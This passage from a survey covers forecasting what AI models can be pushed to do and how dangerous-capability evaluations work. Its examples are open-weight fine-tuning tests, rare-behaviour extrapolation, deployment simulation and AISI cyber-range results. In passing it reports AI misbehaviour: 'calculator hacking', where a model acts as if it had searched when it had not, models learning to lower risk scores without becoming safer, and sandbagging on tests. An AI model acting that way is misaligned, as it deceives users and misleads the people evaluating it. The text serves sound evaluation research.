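Kimi K3.1 Pro also differs from the models in *Deep Ignorance* because Moonshot started from a model that had already finished pre-training. Removing security data from the later stages could not erase what K3 had already learned. Most of the lost ability may therefore still be latent, and a forecaster should expect fine-tuning on security tasks to restore it fairly quickly. The version that kept the security data makes this prediction unusually easy to test because it shows a score that the same model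 can reach, although targeted training could raise that score further.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a retraining test. An independent evaluation, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new cyber ranges. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. The model could therefore still do roughly what the best closed models could a few months earlier, even after the removal. Maier notes that Moonshot aimed only to keep the model's hacking ability behind that of closed models already available to the public, not to make it low.

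### Estimating the worst case before releasing weights

A developer about to release weights would like to know the highest score anyone could reach by modifying the model. Moonshot's 81% describes the model as released, so it doesn't estimate this maximum. OpenAI tried to estimate it for gpt-oss in 2025 by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to High capability, a level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

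For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with other models. They had trained the biology version with RL on tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, the main closed model in the comparison, which the company had already placed below High capability in both areas. OpenAI's internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability, even when fine-tuned with the company's own advanced training methods.

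To answer the second question, OpenAI ran its biology tests on other open models. On most of the tests, at least one other model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

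The comparison with o3 is useful because the two models took the same tests, but if OpenAI had elicited o3 poorly and wrongly placed it below High capability, a score below o3's would not show that gpt-oss was below that level too. The comparison also requires the higher-scoring model to be the more dangerous one, which is uncertain when only one of them has had special training on tasks like those in the test.

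Outsiders may later do better than OpenAI did. Few of them could match its training methods or computing budget in 2025, so its attempt was a reasonable proxy for what most attackers could do then. But outsiders can keep trying indefinitely, and research on RL suggests ways they could improve. The algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested left much of the base model's potential unused, so a better algorithm might get much more out of the same weights. Distillation might add reasoning that the original model lacked, and the models available as teachers have improved since 2025.

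However, an attacker who has a much stronger open model to use as a teacher could use that model directly. Over time, the worst harm an old model could be trained to do increases, but the model adds less to what attackers already have. Its absolute danger and its contribution to the overall danger therefore need separate forecasts. The argument that old models add little is weaker for small models, which attackers may want because they run on cheap hardware.

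A developer also has to choose which modifications to test. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, because even simple fine-tuning can vary in the size of the updates, the number of steps and the algorithm. Several studies have also found that the content of the training data matters a lot. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers must consider the whole range of models that others might make from a release, including by merging it with another model or editing its weights directly. It treats adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary test before release. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

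Developers could improve these tests by reporting scores at several amounts of training instead of only the final one. If a model's score on hacking tasks has barely moved between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and a different training method gives the same result, an outsider with a similar budget is less likely to get much further. If the score is still rising at 10,000 steps, the developer stopped training before finding out how high it can go. Reporting these scores would also let outsiders check the developer's estimate after release by training the same weights for longer.

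## Forecasts that were checked against outcomes

A developer's estimate of what others could train a model to do is a forecast, and forecasting methods can be tested by comparing their predictions with what happened. Researchers have done this for forecasts that extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment, from weaker models to stronger ones, and from past benchmark scores to future ones. In most of these studies, they checked the forecast against data they had held back while fitting it, which is an easier test than a real release.

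### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose one query in 100,000 elicits some behaviour from a model. A test of 1,000 queries will miss it about 99% of the time, because (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 is about 0.99. If users then send 10 million queries, the behaviour will appear about 100 times.

If 1,000 independent queries produce no hits, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At a true rate of r, the chance that all 1,000 miss is (1 − r)^1,000, which is about 5% when r is 0.3%. A rate just under that limit would produce nearly 30,000 cases in 10 million queries. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 queries without a hit.

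### Extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour in a single sample. Two queries may both fail in an ordinary test even though one would succeed once in 10,000 samples and the other once in a billion. A tester who knows these probabilities can see how close the test came to eliciting the behaviour.

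Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go. They first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but spreads out very small values, so that one in a million and one in a billion no longer both look like zero. They then rank the queries. In a test of 1,000, about one query in 100 reaches the tenth-highest score, and about one in 1,000 reaches the highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the top of such a ranking follows a straight line:

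ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. They then predict that one query in n will score above −(ln n + b) / a.

The line means that the probability's exponent shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the tenth-highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

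| Number of queries (invented example) | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

The result depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest probability in the test had been one in 30,000, the same calculation would give about one in 310 instead of one in 60 for 100,000 queries. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

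### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. For four Claude models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others to stand in for deployment.

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. For the average to be that high, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method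 underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one query succeeds can be close to 100% even when each query is unlikely to succeed. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a one in 20,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. Forecasts of this chance had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude with a test of 1,000 queries.

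Most of these results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 or more times on each of 10,000 requests and looked for a key term in the replies. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. This may partly be because they took at most 500 samples per request, so the lowest success rate they could measure was 0.2%. Errors can be much larger when forecasting the tiny probabilities of one exact sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

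The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the queries were 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model). Its estimate of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Where nobody had yet seen the behaviour, its advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points against 18.

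### When future queries differ from the test

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and acknowledge that real users may adapt to a new model or find new uses for it. But the method can fail even when the source stays the same. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts that a public dataset marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of 2,050 others, although that set was only eight times larger.

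They split the error into parts:

forecast − outcome ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds of query

The highest scores in any test are partly luck, and this noise makes the forecast slightly too high on average. Curvature, where the true ranking bends away from the line, can cause an error in either direction. The last term, which comes from stronger prompts missing from the test, always makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model never to reveal a password and made 0.32% of the prompts much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these stronger attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No method can use results from the weaker prompts alone to determine how the model will respond to the stronger ones.

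Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast accurate. This cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. For the toxic prompts, they used a gentler version of the training, which cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The method could help a developer, but not an outsider who has to forecast what someone else's model will do. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

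### Cheaper estimates for a single query

Estimating an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this with importance sampling. They steer the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample replies from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

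estimate = average of [P_original(reply) / P_unsafe(reply)] × h

Here h is 1 if an automatic judge labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original model writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version once in five. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. If each harmful sample has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time.

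On 313 harmful requests, the method roughly matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using a tenth as many. The ordinary samples also show how little a single answer reveals:

| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
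| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too high. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never drew a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of appearing to draw one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the most effective of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will get, and estimates for many wordings are more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest probability among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they forecast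 for only about twice as many requests as they tested, and many of those may have been rewordings of the same questions.

### A forecast checked against real users

OpenAI has compared forecasts with real deployments. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used automatic graders to measure how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and used these rates as forecasts. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the release.

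When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54% of the time. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor was about as accurate overall. The simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

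The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that with a perfect match, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors in reproducing the elicitation conditions therefore affected the forecasts more than changes in what users asked.

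A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate small probabilities in stages, without access to the weights. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one and 30% of those produce an extreme one, the overall rate of extreme replies is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote excessively long replies. But their prompts come from a mathematical construction rather than from users, so they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

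### From harmful replies to abilities

Most of the behaviours in these studies are replies that the model could easily write but has learned to avoid, and the methods carry over only in part to abilities. The arithmetic is the same, with a successful attempt in place of a harmful reply. Searching 100,000 prompts for one that gets a model to write a working exploit is also much like searching for a way around its refusals, so in principle a tester could forecast the success rate of the best prompt from a smaller set of prompts.

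In practice, the probabilities are much harder to measure. A difficult task has many correct solutions, so a tester has to run whole attempts instead of calculating the probability of one sentence. The AI Security Institute's longest attempts at hacking challenges cost about $10 each. At that price, 100 attempts with each of 1,000 prompts would cost $1 million. If none succeeded, the tester would have no scores to fit a line to.

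Importance sampling is also harder to apply to difficult tasks, because steering a model away from refusal makes harmful replies more common but doesn't supply missing skill. A tester would need a version of the model that succeeds more often but still produces solutions the original might write. People working on a hard task also learn from each failure, so their later prompts are not random draws from the same distribution as their earlier ones.

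### The emergence law

When no model has yet succeeded at a task, a forecaster can still see how a weak model responds to training. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied emergence, in which models score at chance on a task until they reach a certain strength and then begin to improve. They wanted to predict, from models that still failed, when a stronger model would succeed with only a few solved examples in its prompt.

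They measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss L, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower loss means a stronger model. Their formula for the score is flat up to a turning point and then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, A is the slope and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on the task raises E, so that weaker models start to succeed, and more training examples raise it further. The emergence law describes how E depends on the number of examples D:

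E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues extrapolate from fine-tuned models to prompted ones by setting D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the number of examples in the prompt. Suppose, for example, that improvement begins at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, at 2.1 after 500 and at 2.0 after 50. If the pattern continues, a model with five examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning should begin to improve at 1.9.

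They fitted the law to versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different points in training, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the strongest of the small models to see how far ahead the method could predict:

| Task | Training compute ahead |
|---|---|
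| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from still weaker models failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast within the fourfold range also failed, between two that succeeded, so that range was not fully reliable either. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted performance at a thousand times more compute, but on tasks that models could already partly do. Forecasting is far harder when there are no successes to extrapolate from.

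They also used the law to predict that LLaMA 2 models would begin to improve on a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta's largest open LLaMA 2 model, which solved 0.16% of the problems, has only 70 billion parameters. The example also shows how loose the standard for success is. Going from 70 to 325 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 0.15 nats, so at that scale a forecast that is wrong by 0.1 nats could be wrong about the model's size by a factor of two or more.

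Snell and colleagues leave open whether the fine-tuning in these experiments elicited abilities or taught them. The forecast doesn't depend on the answer, as long as the turning point moves in a regular way.

### Later evidence on emergence

Later research supports using loss to compare models, within limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models with the same perplexity, which is computed directly from the loss, tend to have the same capabilities. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely. Snell and colleagues' models differed mainly in size and in the amount of text they were trained on, so a law fitted to such models may not hold for one that has since been trained with RL for months.

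The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the fourfold range as the method's main limitation. Scores are hard to predict from loss even without emergence. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Small models are more useful for easier questions, such as which of two datasets is better, because answering them doesn't require predicting the score either dataset will produce. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes research on training data selection that used only 0.01% of the final compute and made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable.

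Random variation between training runs also limits forecasts. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size from different random starting points. On a simple repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while others of the same size did. All the models of the two largest sizes succeeded, but at different points in training. Snell and colleagues had only one series of saved models for each size, so their error estimates could not include this variation.

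Some of this random variation becomes predictable once training is under way. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting points. The models learned to continue a pattern from earlier in the text after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. Shortly before this, part of each model learned to look back at the previous token. From this change, Howe predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

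Howe then tested the rule on new models without changing it further. It was right for all ten models of a different width and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language, with no false alarms. It failed when Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. The alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn the ability. Halving the learning rate also more than doubled the delay, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. This prediction was right in all five new runs. The method requires someone to know in advance which internal change comes before the ability, and nobody has identified such a change for skills such as finding software flaws.

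### Forecasts of agent scores for 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts in February 2025 for January 2026, and made separate ones for low and high elicitation. They used only a model's release date and its Elo rating, which Chatbot Arena calculates from people's choices between two models' answers:

Elo = c × date + d

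score = 1 / (1 + e^−(g × Elo + h))

They fitted the straight line to the best models at each date and the S-shaped curve to all models. When they checked this on 38 older models and six question-answering tests, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Some of these checks covered only two months, so they gave little evidence about a forecast almost a year ahead.

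Low elicitation meant a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. High elicitation meant the best publicly reported score with any scaffold. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

Results from 2026 allow a check of both forecasts. The closest match to low elicitation is a SWE-bench leaderboard that gives every model the same simple loop and a command line. The team says it does not tune this set-up for higher scores. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) points out that the scores do not come from the companies that make the models. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first, with 76.8%. For high elicitation, There's AI For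 That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Anthropic's own score for the same model, 80.9% in November 2025.

| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% (run in February) |
| High elicitation, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Gap between them | 33 points | 4 points |
| 90% with high elicitation | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| 90% with low elicitation | January 2028 | by September 2026 |

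The forecast for the best scores was good, though 6 points too high for January. Its date for reaching 90% was about right, since insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. The low-elicitation forecast was much too pessimistic. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 with the simple scaffold on 1 September 2026, at least 16 months before the predicted date for 90%. That run used about 1.1 million tokens per problem, within the limit Pimpale and colleagues had set.

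The forecasts separated low from high elicitation, but the predicted difference had almost disappeared by the target date. The forecasters had warned that models trained to reason at length might beat the forecasts. Such models probably do by default some of what the elaborate scaffolds of 2024 made them do, just as models came to reason step by step without chain-of-thought prompting. Models may also have seen some of the public test problems in training, which would raise scores with any scaffold.

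The gap remains for some models and benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a command-line scaffold with OpenAI's own coding tool on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. OpenAI's tool raised GPT-5's score by 25 points and GPT-5.4's by only 4, but it raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model, by 15. Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by 4 points, but its score on CORE-Bench rose by 36 when testers changed the scaffold, so a forecaster could not have inferred either gap from the other.

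The other forecasts are harder to check. Pimpale and colleagues predicted 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.73 on RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 97% on a pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench, which is not on the same scale as the forecast. Only one benchmark has a clear result, so it is too early to call the method reliable, even for predicting the best scores.

### What has to stay the same

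Each kind of forecast extends a trend in one quantity and assumes that other things stay the same. For budget curves that quantity is tokens, and for parameter-count curves it is the number of trained parameters.

| Forecast | What increases | What has to stay the same | Longest range checked | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Number of queries | The model, its set-up and the mix of queries | 900 times as many queries | The test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of query |
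| Snell and colleagues | Training compute | The type of model and training, and the link between loss and ability | About 4 times the compute | The available models are too weak |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Time | The pace of progress and the effect of scaffolds | About 11 months | New models need less elicitation |

These ranges are hard to compare. The 900-fold increase in queries took Jones and colleagues only from 100 queries to 90,000, while users send popular models billions a day. A fourfold increase in compute represents about a year and a half of progress at the pace Pimpale and colleagues cite, with the compute of large training runs doubling about every nine months.

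None of these methods predicts what a new scaffold will do for an existing model. Jones and colleagues assume that the scaffold stays the same, and Snell and colleagues predict only the result of a fixed prompt. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores at two levels of elicitation by extending the trend for each level, but they did not model what makes a scaffold help. To forecast the gain from a new scaffold, someone would have to record how much each new scaffold adds for each new model, on many tasks.

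OpenAI's simulation comes closest to building a record of forecasts checked against outcomes, though it covers misbehaviour rather than ability. It produces 20 forecasts at every release and scores them with the same graders. A developer could do the same for abilities by predicting, before each release, how often users will succeed at a fixed list of tasks, and then counting how often they do.

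## Dangerous-capability evaluations in practice

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities mainly to decide whether to release the models, and they rarely record forecasts. The decision still depends on a forecast that users will not get much more out of the model than the testers did. A published evaluation is best read as a case report of what one team tried on one model, so that readers can judge whether the team tried enough to support its conclusion.

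### From a threat to a release decision

An evaluation begins with a threat, such as a small criminal group using a model to break into hospital networks. Testers can't stage the real harm, so they choose a proxy task, for instance an attack on a simulated network. They elicit the best performance they can on it and compare the score with a threshold. Based on the result, the developer releases the model, adds safeguards, restricts access or holds it back.

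How well a proxy matches the threat depends on who the attacker is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's existing resources to a partly built ladder to which AI adds rungs. A model that explains laboratory methods adds little for an expert who already knows them, and may not be enough for a novice without a laboratory. CSIS therefore wants testers to name the attacker, the obstacle that the model removes, and the human and physical obstacles that remain.

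Two results in biology show how much the choice of proxy matters. In one study cited by CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group succeeded, that would mean about 34% with the model.) But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Writing a protocol is only one step, so the results can both be right. The trial could also have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, two equal groups would have produced about four and eight successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Better elicitation would not settle this, because the uncertainty is about what people can do in a laboratory with the model's advice.

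The conclusions a proxy task can support depend on its difficulty. If a well-elicited model fails a task that is easier than causing the real harm, it probably can't cause the harm either, but passing proves little. If the task is as hard as causing the harm, passing is strong evidence of danger, while failing is weak evidence of safety. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, complained in early 2025 that existing tests could not "rule in" serious risks. If a developer has only easy tests, their results no longer help it make decisions once its models pass them.

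### Elicitation protocols

The AI Security Institute has a checklist for elicitation experiments, and METR has published guidelines. Both aim to avoid misleadingly low scores. METR recommends testing a helpful-only model, because a refusal gives no information about ability. *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* gives a more general reason to let testers do more with a model than users can. If the testers still fail to elicit an ability, that is stronger evidence that users will fail too. For a model available only through the developer's service, this might mean removing the safety filters and letting the testers fine-tune. If the worry is that someone will steal the weights, the testers need much deeper access.

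The AI Security Institute's researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. Both organisations want testers to improve their prompts and scaffolds on development tasks that are separate from the final test. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on the same 100 tasks, and each prompt gives the model a 30% chance of solving each task. The scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the best of the 50 will probably score near 40%. On new tasks, the same prompt would score about 30%. The development tasks must still resemble the test, or the tester may choose a prompt that works badly on it.

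Testers should also read the failed attempts. For example, a model might solve 30 of 100 tasks and fail another 20 because a tool crashed. If it would solve those 20 at the same rate as the other 80, fixing the tool would raise its score to 37.5%. If it would solve all 20, its score would rise to 50%. Testers can therefore estimate a range for this part of the elicitation gap before fixing the tool, which they can rarely do for the gain from a new prompt or scaffold.

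METR also recommends a safety margin for improvements that come after the test. A developer can build this into the score at which it acts:

alert level = dangerous level − expected later gain − measurement error

If a score of 60% would be dangerous, later scaffolds might add 15 points, and the measurement error is 5 points, the developer should act at 40%. The gain from later scaffolds is hard to predict. The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 69 points on one group of memory-flaw tests and by 6 on another. A 69-point margin would put the alert level below zero, so every model would trigger it, but a 6-point margin would have missed the larger gain. Barnett and Thiergart raise the same objection more generally, arguing that a developer knows its protections must allow for more than the tests found, but not how much more.

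The appropriate amount of elicitation effort depends partly on the attacker. The AI Security Institute considers whether an attacker could build a scaffold, knows enough about the subject to judge the model's answers, and can pay for the compute.

The Institute also thinks that strong elicitation today may show what later models will do more easily. The SWE-bench results give this idea some support, though one benchmark cannot show that it works in general. A newer model with a simple scaffold scored closer to what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored a year earlier, with the best public scaffold of early 2025, than to Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecast.

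### Company policies and the EU code

The large developers have promised in their safety policies to test models roughly as a capable attacker would use them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available. Anthropic's October 2024 policy assumed that attackers might get past a model's safeguards or steal its weights. It therefore called for testing models without safety training and allowing for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Companies revise these policies, so readers have to compare an evaluation with the version in force when the company ran it.

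Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its July 2025 safety chapter, signatories whose models may pose systemic risks agree to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and to reduce the risk of sandbagging. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and later gains in capability. The code gives no formula for the margin, so two signatories could choose very different ones and both claim to comply.

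Similarly, the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers without specifying what this means in practice, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An evaluator who has a week with the version of a model that ordinary users get can still prove that an ability exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence of what a determined user could do in a year.

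### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested its hacking ability:

| Test | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag challenges | 5 per task | up to 50 million | 73% success |
| The Last Ones (company network) | 10 | up to 100 million | finished 3 times; 22 of 32 steps on average |
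| Cooling Tower (industrial control) | not stated | up to 100 million | never finished |

AISI told the model to attack the systems and gave it access to the simulated networks. AISI does not mention fine-tuning or say whether it used a helpful-only version. It expected scores to keep rising with more than 100 million tokens but gives no numerical safety margin.

AISI concluded that the model could "at least" attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. This follows from the results, because a success proves that the model has the ability, however little the testers did to elicit it. AISI did not extend the conclusion to well-defended networks. Its test ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

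Three successes in ten attempts leave the success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Where the rate falls in that range may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying, but it would matter a great deal to one who has a single chance before the defenders notice.

The failure on Cooling Tower needs more careful reading. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, so it would be natural to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. But AISI reports that the model got stuck on the parts of the range that involve ordinary IT systems. The chance of finishing can be divided in two:

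P(finish) = P(get through the IT part) × P(complete the industrial part, having reached it)

If every attempt stops in the IT part, the tester learns only about the first factor, because a model with no skill in industrial control and one with great skill would both score zero. AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at this kind of attack. To find out, a tester could start some attempts with the IT part already complete. This would also be the right test if the feared attacker were an insider who already had access to the control network.

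About a month after this result, a newer version became the first model to complete the range (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). This would have surprised anyone who had taken the earlier result as evidence of a weakness in industrial control. The newer version may have been no better at industrial control than the old one, since an improvement in the IT part alone could have produced the same change.

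The newer version also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the older version. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five by chance. The completions of Cooling Tower are more informative, because the older version never completed it.

Release decisions also depend on more than test scores. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release and started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, Anthropic either had other evidence or drew the line at a lower level of risk, and the benchmark scores don't show which.

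### Two developers' conclusions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. A decision to apply such safeguards depends much less on elicitation than a decision to forgo them because a model failed a test. Suppose a model needs 50% on some test to count as High and scores 70% with a plain prompt. A better scaffold might raise the score to 85%, but the model would count as High either way.

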